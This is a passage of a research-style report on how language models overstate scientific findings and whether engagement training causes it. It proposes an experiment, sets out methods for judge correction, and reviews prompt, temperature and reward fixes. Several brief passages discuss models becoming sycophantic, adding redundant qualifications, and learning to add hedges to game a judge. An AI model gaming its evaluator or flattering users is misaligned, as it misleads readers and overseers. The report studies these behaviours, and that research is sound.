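Someone can explain the coffee study vividly without expressing sympathy. Ibrahim's rewriting prompt called for validating the user's feelings, which may encourage a model to agree with the user's beliefs too. Clear examples and a lively opening don't encourage that agreement. In that respect, the warm models may lose more accuracy than models trained only to explain things engagingly.

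They may understate it in another respect. In both ShareGPT experiments, the models only imitated answers that GPT-4o had rewritten, with instructions to preserve the facts in every answer. Neither experiment involved an audience's choices, the subject of the previous section, and a person choosing the more engaging of two retellings may well choose the one that claims more.

The warm answers may not even have kept the same content as the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten messages, but if 2% of all the rewrites had introduced an error, a sample of that size would contain none of them more than a third of the time. They prompted GPT-4o to preserve facts and technical accuracy but didn't mention hedges, which Belem and colleagues found that models often drop when they rewrite. The retrained models may therefore have learned to overstate directly from some of the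 warm answers.

In a small additional experiment closer to preference training, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward based mainly on how empathetic another model judged its answers to be. Its empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points. This was a single run with no comparison model trained on a different reward, so it also leaves open whether the empathy reward or the retraining itself caused the loss.

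Neither study tested models on retelling a finding from a source. Ibrahim's judge accepted any answer that contained the correct information somewhere. For example, a model asked whether coffee is linked to fewer strokes could probably have passed with "Yes, and it's lovely to know your morning cup is protecting you!", even though that answer presents an association as cause and effect and applies it to the reader.

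## Designing a test of whether engagement training caused the loss

No known study has trained a model for engagement and then scored all three kinds of overstatement. The closest before-and-after comparison of wording is a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Belem and colleagues. It compared models at different stages and found that a preference for words that strengthen certainty emerged after training on human feedback. Those models were answering questions, not retelling a source. The protocol below is an original proposal for the missing study, and nobody has run it.

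### The versions to train

Researchers would start with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, because preference training might already have made it overstate findings. They would give it the abstracts of several thousand studies and have it write eight short retellings of each for general readers. Each version of the model would be trained to imitate retellings from this pool, with the same number of examples and the same settings, so the versions would differ only in the rule for choosing which retellings to train on.

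| Version | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Starting model | nothing further |
| Random | one of the eight retellings, drawn by lot |
| Engaging | the most engaging of the eight |
| Accurate and engaging | the most engaging of those that don't overstate the study |
| Accurate | one drawn by lot from those that don't overstate the study |

If all eight retellings of a study overstate it, no version trains on that study.

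Comparing the random version with the starting model measures the effect of retraining itself, as the no-tone control did in the warmth experiments. One model writes every candidate here, so differences between the versions can't come from who wrote their examples, as they could with that control.

The main test compares the engaging version with the random one. Both had the same amount of retraining on the same studies, so a consistent difference must come from choosing engaging examples.

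The accurate and engaging version shows how the harm arises. If it overstates no more than the accurate version, the engaging version was probably copying overstatements in its examples, and filtering them out would solve the problem. If it overstates more than the accurate version, an engaging style may lead to stronger claims even when every example is sound. The filter could also have missed some overstatements, so people should check a sample of the examples it kept.

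The test must use one definition of "engaging" throughout. For instance, readers could compare two retellings of the same paper and pick the one they would rather keep reading. They shouldn't see the paper itself, because a chatbot's users seldom do. A reward model trained on the readers' choices would then rank each set of eight retellings.

Picking the best of eight selects more strongly than El and Zou's choice between two posts. Researchers could strengthen the selection further by having each trained version write new candidates and repeating the process. If overstatement kept rising with each round in the engaging version but not in the random one, that would be stronger evidence that engagement training caused the loss than a difference after one round.

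Researchers should also train each version about five times with different random seeds, because runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different models. If runs of the same version differ in accuracy as much as the versions do, the result is weak evidence that engagement training caused the loss.

### Scoring the same findings in every version

Every version would retell the same new findings, taken from studies published after the cutoff of the model's original training data, so that it can't repeat press coverage from that data. About half the sources should be cautious reports of correlations and half should be firm claims from randomized trials, so that the retellings can shift toward either stronger or weaker claims.

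The prompt and sampling settings also have to stay the same across versions. When Belem and colleagues made their models always choose the most probable next token, certainty distortion increased by 9% to 20%, mostly through upward shifts. A change in settings could therefore look like an effect of training.

Scorers use the methods in the three scoring sections to judge whether each retelling overstates causal strength, certainty or scope, giving a separate yes/no score for each. They also score understatement of each. They shouldn't know which model version produced the retelling.

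Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty, and readers may well prefer shorter retellings. If engagement training shortens the text and that removes hedges, the training has still caused the overstatement, so adjusting for length would hide a real effect. Researchers should first report the total difference, without adjusting for length. They can then train a second pair of versions on candidates of nearly equal length to test whether choosing for engagement does harm other than by shortening the text.

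Finally, new readers have to compare the engaging version's retellings with the random version's. If they don't prefer the engaging version's, the experiment hasn't tested engagement training. Detecting a 55% preference with 80% power takes about 780 independent comparisons.

### How many findings the test needs

Because both versions retell the same findings, only the findings on which they differ carry information about which is worse. Let b be the share that the random version reports properly and the engaging version overstates, and c the share for which the reverse is true. The number of findings needed is approximately

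n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The formula is for McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results.

Suppose that 14% of findings become overstated and 6% stop being so. Then b + c is 0.20, b − c is 0.08, and

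n = [1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.440]² / 0.0064 ≈ 243

If the two versions retold different findings and overstated 30% and 38% of them, each version would need about 550 findings. Pairing therefore saves more than half the work. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more findings. If 12% of findings became overstated and 8% stopped being overstated, the paired test would need about 980.

Testing all three kinds of overstatement makes a false positive more likely. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this, but it raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required sample size from 243 to about 325.

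These numbers account for chance in which findings are in the test, but not for variation between training runs. Testing on 243 findings can therefore show that one trained model overstates more than another, but showing that the training recipe caused the difference requires repeated runs.

Findings from the same paper also tend to be overstated together, so counting them as independent would make the result look too precise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calculated its margins of error by resampling whole papers because its pairs of review comments raised a similar problem. Using one finding per paper avoids the problem.

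### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A model judge's raw rate of overstatement is usually wrong, in a predictable way. Its *sensitivity* is the share of overstated retellings that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of sound retellings that it passes. The rate it reports is

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate:

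true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, a reported overstatement rate of 30% is corrected to (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 28.6%, and a reported 38% is corrected to 40%. The lower rate falls because false alarms outnumber misses when overstatement is less common. The reverse is true at the higher rate, so it rises. The correction therefore widens the difference from 8 points to 11.4.

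The correction adds uncertainty because researchers must estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from retellings that people have labelled. Suppose they have 100 labelled overstated retellings and 100 labelled sound ones for each version. Combining the variance formula given by Lee and colleagues with the paired design then gives a range of about −1 to 24 points for the true difference. The range would be about 3.5 to 19 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly. A test with 243 findings can therefore look adequate before the correction but fail to show a clear effect after it.

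Those labels would take 400 human readings. With 486, people could score all 243 findings in both versions without a judge. That is probably better for the main comparison, though several people would have to score each retelling for certainty, since they often disagree. A judge is more useful for the whole experiment, because four trained versions with five runs each, plus the starting model, would produce about 5,100 retellings.

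Using one set of labels to correct every version is tempting but dangerous. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that when a judge's accuracy differs between two models, a shared correction can reverse the result. This could easily happen here. An engaging version might replace crude overstatements with smooth ones that are harder to catch, as in this invented case:

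| | Random version | Engaging version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of overstatement | 30% | 36% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rate the judge reports | 31% | 28% |
| After correcting both with the random version's figures | 30% | 26% |
| After correcting each with its own figures | 30% | 36% |

The shared correction turns a rise of 6 points into a fall of 4. Fiedler found such a reversal with real models on biology questions, where the judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. One judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. A value of zero would mean its verdicts carried no information. The correction divides by this value, so it magnifies any mistake when the value is small.

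Fiedler recommends reporting the number for each model with its margin of error before trusting a shared correction. If chance could explain the difference between the models, that doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe, especially when the two models are nearly tied, so separate labels for each version are worth the effort.

### Testing the judge on overstated claims

A judge that does well at general fact-checking may still miss overstatement. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on turning research papers into policy briefs and on checking claims against papers. They report that models often labelled partly supported or overstated claims as fully supported. They attribute this error to weak attention to scope and caveats, but give no rate for the error.

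The rates they do give are for claims that contradict the paper. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted 18% of contradicted scientific claims and Gemma-3-12B accepted 6%, while most of the larger models accepted less than 1%. The two results are compatible, because a judge could reject every claim that contradicts a study and still accept one that exaggerates it. For example, "coffee causes strokes" contradicts the nurses' study, whereas "coffee prevents strokes" matches the direction of its finding but overstates it.

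A judge's accuracy also depends on the source of the claims. Llama-3.3-70B scored 99 out of 100 on claims that another language model had written for the benchmark, but 61 on claims from existing fact-checking datasets. Two human evaluators scored 84 and 92 on samples of 25 claims from those datasets. A judge validated only on overstatements that a model wrote for a test may therefore do worse on those that a trained version produces by itself.

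Easy cases can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. In one check of their scoring, Wu and colleagues showed a policy expert the five summaries their judge had rated highest and the five it had rated lowest. The expert agreed with the judge on all ten, but most summaries fall between these extremes.

A better check would start with accurate retellings and change one thing at a time. One edit turns "may prevent" into "prevents", another turns "was associated with" into "prevents", and a third removes the mention of nurses. Other edits should change the wording but not the claim, to count how often the judge flags a retelling that is still accurate. Researchers should report the judge's accuracy for each kind of edit, since earlier programs did worst on the dropped "may". They should then test the judge on real retellings from every version, labelled by people.

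### A cheaper test without training

Before training anything, researchers can use *best-of-n selection* to test how selecting for engagement affects accuracy. They have the starting model write n retellings of a finding, score them with the engagement reward model, and keep the one with the highest score. With n = 1 the output is the model's ordinary answer, and a larger n selects more strongly for engagement. They then plot how the share of kept retellings that overstate the finding changes as n grows. A single pool of 64 retellings per finding is enough for the whole curve, because they can draw smaller sets from it.

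The model's weights never change, so damage from retraining can't explain a rise. The method can also increase engagement among real users. The chatbot company Chai used it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, with a reward model trained to predict whether users would keep talking. Chai did not measure accuracy, but in live tests the approach lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A reward model trained on 125,000 examples lengthened them by about 9%, while one trained on 24 million lengthened them by about 50%. A flat curve from a weak engagement scorer would therefore prove little.

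Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the change that selection causes in any scored behaviour. For overstatement it is

change in the overstated share = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

Here g is 1 if a retelling overstates the finding and 0 if it doesn't. U is the share of the model's own retellings that score no higher than this one, so it is near 1 for the most engaging. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Raising U to a high power shrinks it almost to zero for all but the top retellings, so only those matter when n is large. If overstated retellings scored slightly higher on average but the highest-scoring ones were careful, the curve could rise at first and then fall.

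The table shows how steep the curve might be when 30% of the starting model's retellings are overstated. The second column assumes that an overstated retelling outscores a careful one 60% of the time, and that the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width. The third column assumes that an overstated retelling always outscores a careful one.

| n | Overstated, 60% preference | Overstated, complete preference | Upper bound on distance from the starting model |
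|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 34% | 51% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 38% | 76% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 44% | 99.7% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 49% | over 99.9% | 3.17 |

The last column is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.84 for n = 16. It gives an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance used in the preference-training penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers have often treated the formula as exact. The bound is close to the true distance when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, as with long retellings. It can be far too high for one-line headlines, where the same few answers recur. In an extreme example with only two equally likely answers, Beirami and colleagues show that the true distance never exceeds 0.69, however large n becomes.

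Researchers can use the bound to roughly compare the curve with a trained model whose distance they have measured. The model may still overstate more or less than the curve indicates at that distance, because training can change the model in other ways.

A falling error curve doesn't show that the scorer is harmless either. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) applied best-of-n selection with the preference model used to train Claude 2. Two of the measured forms of sycophancy became less common, but the chosen answers were still consistently more sycophantic than those chosen by a preference model built to avoid sycophancy. Researchers should therefore draw a second curve for the same pool, selecting the most engaging of the accurate retellings, and have new readers compare the retellings chosen each way. If readers like both equally, the overstatement did not add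 engagement.

Best-of-n can select only from what the starting model already writes, while repeated training can make rare wording common and extend a habit to prompts outside the training set. Best-of-n is therefore most useful for testing whether an engagement scorer rewards overstatement, and the full training experiment is most useful for finding out what a model learns from that scorer.

### Results that could mislead

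Several patterns in the scores could look like an answer to the question without being one.

| Apparent result | What may have happened | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The engaging version overstates more | Its retellings are shorter, and hedges went with the lost words | The difference shrinks between versions trained on candidates of equal length |
| The engaging version overstates more | The judge objects to its lively style | The judge also flags lively retellings that people consider accurate |
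| The engaging version overstates less | It hedges everything | Understatement rises, especially for firm findings from randomized trials |
| The engaging version overstates less | The judge rewards hedges wherever they appear | Adding "experts may disagree" to an overstated retelling changes the verdict |
| The engaging version overstates less | It teases the reader and leaves the finding out | More retellings contain no claim to score |
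| All trained versions overstate more | Retraining damaged the model | The random version rises as much as the engaging one |
| No version differs | The reward model failed to capture engagement | New readers don't prefer the engaging version |
| No version differs | The starting model already overstated nearly everything | Its own rate leaves almost no room for a rise |

The judge that rewards hedges is the hardest of these to notice, because it can affect the training as well as the scores. If the same judge also filtered the training examples for the accurate and engaging version, that version would learn to add hedges and then score well for them. "Studies suggest that coffee prevents strokes, though more research is needed" might pass, even though it presents a correlation as a cause and leaves out the nurses. Researchers should use one judge to filter the examples and a different one,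 or people, to score the results.

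## Limiting overstatement without retraining

Users who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt, switch models, adjust the settings, ask for a second pass, or check the answer themselves. The studies of prompts, settings and second passes measured how carefully the models wrote, but not whether readers still found the text engaging.

### Asking for accuracy

The obvious first step is to ask for an accurate summary. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts. The first was a plain request for a summary. The second added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study. The third included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table shows the percentage of summaries with a generalized conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had one themselves.

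| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Overall, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.9 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee say this made such conclusions about twice as likely, but the average of the six percentages rose only from 53% to 64%. DeepSeek accounted for more than half of that rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose rate fell, and its drop of seven summaries in 100 could be chance.

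Asking for accuracy made the two oldest models' errors more one-sided, but not much more common. Across all 200 abstracts in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo broadened the scope of 23 after the simple request and 33 after the request for accuracy, while the number it narrowed fell from 9 to 2. The total number of abstracts whose scope it changed therefore rose only from 32 to 35, and GPT-4 Turbo's total rose from 49 to 51. DeepSeek did get much worse, broadening 67 of the 100 medical abstracts after the request for accuracy, compared with 29 after the simple request.

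Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the request to avoid inaccuracies may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They stress that nobody has tested whether this effect, called ironic rebound, happens in models. A simpler explanation may be that the model does not treat changing "had fewer strokes" to "have fewer strokes" as an inaccuracy, so the request does not prevent the change. The request may also have produced longer summaries, which have more chances to include a generalized claim, and one such claim is enough for a summary to count as generalized.

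### Naming the fault

Belem and colleagues had more success with different wording. They added three instructions one at a time: "Preserve semantics of the original text", then "Do not hallucinate", then "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news-style text, averaged over five models.

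"Do not hallucinate" is a vague prohibition, much like "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The first two instructions that Belem and colleagues added reduced shifts in certainty in both directions. If vague prohibitions caused the fault they forbid, as the pink elephant explanation holds, adding "do not hallucinate" should have made these shifts more frequent. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the models, the task and the kind of overstatement were all different.

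Only the third instruction, which named certainty, removed the bias toward raising it. In paraphrases, the first two instructions lowered the share of findings that gained certainty from 26.7% to 24.6%, and the third lowered it to 19.4%. The share that lost certainty fell less across the three instructions, from about 24% to 21%. About 40% of findings therefore still changed in certainty, though some of those changes must be noise from the judge. Belem and colleagues conclude that such prompts rebalance the errors more than they prevent them.

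The most likely reason for the difference between the studies is that only one request named the feature the researchers scored. To confirm this, someone would have to try both wordings on the same models and score both scope and certainty. Reporting each model separately would also help, because an average over five models could fail to show that one got worse, just as the overall odds ratio of 1.9 doesn't show Claude's improvement.

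The added instructions that led to the large improvement in the news-style rewrites may also have made the models write less like journalists. Belem and colleagues didn't measure whether the rewrites still read like news, so a publisher who wants a lively story would need to check both accuracy and style.

For the coffee study, a request that names the faults might read:

> Explain this finding in a lively way for general readers. Say who took part and how much coffee they drank. Report the results in the past tense. Keep "may" wherever the article uses it, and don't turn an association into a cause. If the article makes a firm claim, keep it firm.

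No known study has tested this combination. In the closest proposal, Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add a hidden instruction to every prompt telling the model to use the past tense. That would almost certainly improve scores on their test, which mostly measures tense. It might help readers less, because they often take past-tense findings to apply widely too, and a model could follow the instruction but still overstate a finding by writing "Coffee prevented strokes".

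### Choosing another model

Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend using Claude, or older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, because their summaries stayed closest to the abstracts in scope. This advice is now out of date. When Belem and colleagues tested rewrites in news style, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that most often changed the certainty of findings, while GPT-5.4 mini did so least often, in 39.5% of rewrites. GPT-5.4 mini also judged the rewrites and might have favoured its own, but a separate classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order.

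The two studies measured different things, so Claude models could still be good at preserving scope. But a model's brand is a poor predictor of how its next version will do on a particular task. A publisher would learn more by running 50 of its own stories through each candidate model and comparing the results with the papers.

### Lowering the temperature

Many programming interfaces let users set a *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 1, it picks tokens according to those probabilities. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

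The two studies disagree about whether this helps.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Generalized conclusions | Changes in certainty |
| Task | Summarizing abstracts | Rewriting single findings, as a paraphrase or as news |
| Comparison | Temperature 0 against 0.7 | Temperature 0 against 1, choosing only among the likeliest tokens that make up 90% of the probability |
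| Result at temperature 0 | Odds 76% lower | Changes 9% to 20% more common |

Peters and Chin-Yee write that generalized conclusions were 76% less likely at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but the figure refers to odds, which makes the improvement look bigger than it is. If half of the summaries at temperature 0.7 had such conclusions, the rate at temperature 0 would be about 19%, not the 12% that "76% less likely" suggests. Given the standard error they report, the reduction in the odds could also be anywhere from about 50% to 88%.

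The two studies' results come from mostly or entirely different models. The temperature-0 result in the first study rests on 400 of the 4,900 summaries. Those 400 must have come from the models that the researchers accessed through an API, which were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 2. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Greedy decoding made certainty shift more often in all five models, and the increase was largest in Llama. Most of the additional shifts were toward greater certainty. Belem and colleagues note that this contrasts with earlier studies in which a lower temperature reduced other kinds of distortion.

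Both results could be right, because a low temperature makes a model's most probable wording more common, whether that wording is cautious or bold. Suppose that, after the word "coffee", a model gives "may" a probability of 40% and "prevents" 60%. It will write "may" in 40% of its answers at temperature 1, in 36% at temperature 0.7, and never at temperature 0. If the probabilities were reversed, it would write "may" every time at temperature 0.

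When a model summarizes an abstract, its most likely wording may be close to the abstract's own, including the past tense, but when it rewords a single sentence, its most likely wording may be a stock phrase that sounds more certain than the source. This hypothesis would be easy to test. Researchers could have one model with an adjustable temperature, such as Llama 3.3 70B, both summarize and paraphrase the same abstracts at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. Scoring every output for both scope and certainty would show whether the task, the measure or the choice of models explains the conflict.

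Until someone does this, temperature 0 isn't a dependable remedy for overstatement. Its one clear advantage is that a publisher who finds a fault in the output can usually reproduce it. Many chatbots also don't let users change the temperature.

### Asking the model to look again

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to reconsider. Okumura tested this with the advisory prompts described in the section on causal claims, following each first answer in the same conversation with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows how many answers out of 60 named a specific problem with inferring a cause.

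| Model | First answer | Second answer | Recovered, among first answers that lacked caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8 | 60 | 52 of 52 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 59 | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 56 | 45 of 49 (91.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 44 | 40 of 56 (71.4%) |

These are large effects for one short sentence. The models' answers covered problems such as confounding and reverse causation even though the sentence didn't mention them, but it did name the topic on which the judge scored the answers. Okumura didn't try a neutral request such as "please think about it again", so any request to revise might have produced part of the improvement. Okumura also points out that the second answer followed the first in one conversation. A model given both requests at the start might do just as well, which would make the second pass unnecessary.

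The study can't show whether a model told to doubt causal claims will also doubt sound ones. Okumura built all six scenarios around correlations that couldn't establish a cause, so a model that questioned every causal claim would have scored perfectly.

The follow-up could also lead a model to weaken sound claims, because models can be too cautious. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to prepare paragraphs for peer review, most of the qualifications it added were redundant. To measure this risk, researchers could send the same follow-up after accurate retellings of randomized trials. The model should not weaken a sound claim such as "coffee prevented strokes in this trial." The share of sound claims it weakens matters as much as the share of unsound claims it corrects.

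A second pass on a retelling should also compare its claims with the source. In the follow-up, Okumura asked the model only to think again about causes, not to check its wording against a text. For a retelling, the follow-up could instead be: "List any claim here that is stronger or weaker than the article's, and quote the article's wording. If there are none, say so." This lets the model leave sound claims alone, and the quotations make its answer easy to check.

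Simply asking for another rewrite is a bad idea. When models paraphrased their own X-ray sentences several times, the sentences kept gaining certainty.

Okumura suggests that a model that took no part in writing the advice should check it, but hasn't tested this. Belem and colleagues propose something similar for rewriting, which is to generate several versions and reject those that a checker finds more or less certain than the source. If each rewrite independently had a 40% chance of changing the certainty, all five in a batch would do so only 1% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a model probably changes the certainty of some findings every time, and the checker makes mistakes too. Still, this method suits a publisher well, since an editor can pick the liveliest version that passes.

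### Having people check

The press team of *Science* and its sister journals, part of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), spent a year testing whether a model could do some of its work. The team sends reporters about five news briefs a week, each 250 to 350 words long according to Grammar Girl's interview with the trial's leader. *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (Eisenstadt, 2025) reports that the trial began in December 2023 and that ChatGPT Plus did not meet the team's standards.

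Eisenstadt, who led the trial, explained the method in the Last Word on Nothing interview *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*. The team gave ChatGPT Plus papers that its writers had already covered. One prompt asked for a general summary, another for a summary accessible to journalists, and a third followed the team's own template. The writer who had covered each paper then compared ChatGPT's summaries with the human version, rated from 1 to 5 how well the summaries would fit into the team's press package and how compelling they were, and explained any objections.

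The writers rated the summaries poorly. According to *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, Briefly's repost of an Ars Technica article, only one summary got a 5 on either question, while the writers gave 30 ratings of 1. They complained that ChatGPT often confused correlation with causation and left out context, such as that soft actuators tend to be very slow. ChatGPT also overused words such as "groundbreaking" and "novel", but stopped when the prompt specifically addressed this. This fits the evidence from Belem and colleagues that naming the fault helps.

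One paper in *Science Advances* reported a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia. ChatGPT's headline was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." That headline moves the claim from step 3 to step 7 on the ladder of causal strength. Eisenstadt told Last Word on Nothing that an editor could catch the error only by reading the whole study, including its methods, which would take more work than the summary saved. Eisenstadt also worried about missed errors, because repairing a reporter's trust takes a long time.

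ChatGPT did better with reviews and commentaries. Eisenstadt thinks this is because people had already interpreted the research in those articles, so the model only had to restate it. Even for these articles, Eisenstadt, a senior writer, doubted that the time saved would make up for the time spent fact-checking, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement of hours.

The trial is a seriously limited test of accuracy because the writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work. Eisenstadt defends this choice because someone who knows the paper will notice if a summary omits the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice, and because blind rating would have added to a busy team's workload. But writers may be hard on a tool that could replace them. The team's white paper, quoted in temilib's post of the same title, acknowledges that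 the assessment couldn't account for human biases. It also says the findings apply only to ChatGPT Plus and the team's own style, and don't rule out using the tool elsewhere.

We also can't tell from the ratings how often ChatGPT overstated a finding, because a summary could get a 1 for being dull. Nobody scored the human versions for the same faults, and people who write press releases also present correlations as causes. The model is also old now. Last Word on Nothing reports that the team has no firm plans to repeat the trial, though Eisenstadt would like someone to run a shorter version.

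A check for overstatement alone could cost less than Eisenstadt fears. An editor who knows a study was observational can recognize "increases schizophrenia risk" as an overstatement. The abstract usually gives the study design, and Yu and colleagues' program could identify the design from abstracts with few mistakes. The editor can then compare the headline, the strongest causal verb and the description of the participants with the abstract. That would catch many overstatements in a few minutes, but it wouldn't catch missing context or an abstract that overstates its own study. A publisher could save the full reading for stories that might change what people eat, take or do.

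### Editing the coffee story

The popular version of the coffee study was "It's official: coffee prevents strokes." An editor can repair it one fault at a time.

| Edited sentence | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| "It's official: coffee drinkers have fewer strokes." | Replaces the causal claim with a comparison |
| "Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes." | Removes the suggestion that one study has settled the matter |
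| "Danish nurses aged 50 to 70 who drank two or three cups of coffee a day had fewer strokes over nine years." | Restores the people, the amount and the period, and uses the past tense |
| The same sentence, followed by "Coffee may have protected them." | Restores the possible cause, with its hedge |

The result is accurate but flat. It also doesn't explain why the study can't settle the question. A livelier version can do both jobs at once:

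> **Coffee-drinking nurses had fewer strokes. Was it the coffee?**
>
> Researchers asked 4,200 Danish nurses aged 50 to 70 how much coffee they drank, then counted strokes for nine years. The nurses who drank two or three cups a day had fewer strokes. Coffee may have protected them, but the nurses chose how much to drink, and those already in poor health may have given it up.

The story's strongest causal claim is now "may have protected", which is at step 5, the same as in the journal article. Like the article, the story states the difference in strokes plainly and hedges only the explanation. Adding "may" to every sentence would have made the researchers sound unsure of what they had counted. The story reports all the results in the past tense and as findings about the nurses.

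The article doesn't mention nurses giving up coffee, so a strict comparison with the source would flag the last sentence as an addition. The sentence is worth keeping because it shows readers what kind of study this was without using the word "observational", and it makes the claim weaker. A careful editor would still ask the researchers whether they had excluded nurses who were already ill, because if they had, the sentence would need a different example.

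The question in the headline, the short sentences and the picture of nurses pouring their own coffee make the text lively without a stronger claim. Unlike "Time for another cup?", the question doesn't imply that coffee works. Many people who read only the headline may still conclude that coffee was the reason, but they will have read that the finding is about nurses and that the cause is an open question.

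## Limiting overstatement by changing what training rewards

Developers can change a model's habits through training, while users can only correct them one answer at a time. Developers decide what raters see, which answers raters compare, what training rewards and how strongly it optimizes for that reward.

### Showing raters the source

A rater who hasn't seen the nurses' study can't tell which of two answers misreports it, so the simplest change is to show raters the abstract. *OpenGenAlign* (2025), a collection of preference data for long texts, similarly gives a model judge the reference text. Its instructions for comparing two summaries make faithfulness to that text the most important criterion and mention "fabricated, misleading, or exaggerated details". They don't mention hedges or scope, so a developer working with research findings would need to add both to the instructions.

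It would also help to ask raters separately which retelling they would rather keep reading and whether either one claims more or less than the abstract. A single overall choice mixes the two judgments. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested the effect of training on such overall choices, using AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a summary. On summaries of Reddit posts, this training lowered the score from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for a small LLaMA model.

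Removing harmful examples from the preference data may not be enough. Zahraei and colleagues suspected that safety data had taught models to misreport claims they rejected, so they trained a model without that data. Supervised fine-tuning still produced a gap of 8.7 points between accepted and rejected claims, and preference optimization added another 11.5. Developers probably also need examples that reward fidelity directly.

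### Pairs that differ in one phrase

Two freely written answers differ in many ways, and a rater's choice doesn't show which difference mattered. In a *matched pair*, the answers differ only in a hedge, a causal verb or a scope phrase, so the reward model can learn to predict the preferred answer only from that difference. The examples below use the nurses' study and an invented randomized trial.

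| Source | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' study | "Coffee may have protected the participants" | "Coffee protected the participants" | Hedge |
| Nurses' study | "Coffee was linked to fewer strokes among the nurses" | "Coffee led to fewer strokes among the nurses" | Causal verb |
| Nurses' study | "Danish nurses who drank coffee had fewer strokes" | "People who drank coffee had fewer strokes" | Scope |
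| Randomized trial | "Coffee protected the participants" | "Coffee may have protected the participants" | Hedge |

The last row is essential. If the hedged answer won every time, the reward model could get every pair right by checking for "may", without using the source. The first and last rows contain the same two sentences with opposite labels, so the reward model can't predict the winner from the wording alone and has to use the source.

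Training can overcorrect a reward model when every pair penalises the same feature. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list, then trained reward models to reject the results. Across the five features, the share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with most human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For vagueness alone, it fell by 22.8 percentage points. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Pairs that always penalise "prevents" could likewise teach a reward model to penalise causal claims even when a trial supports them.

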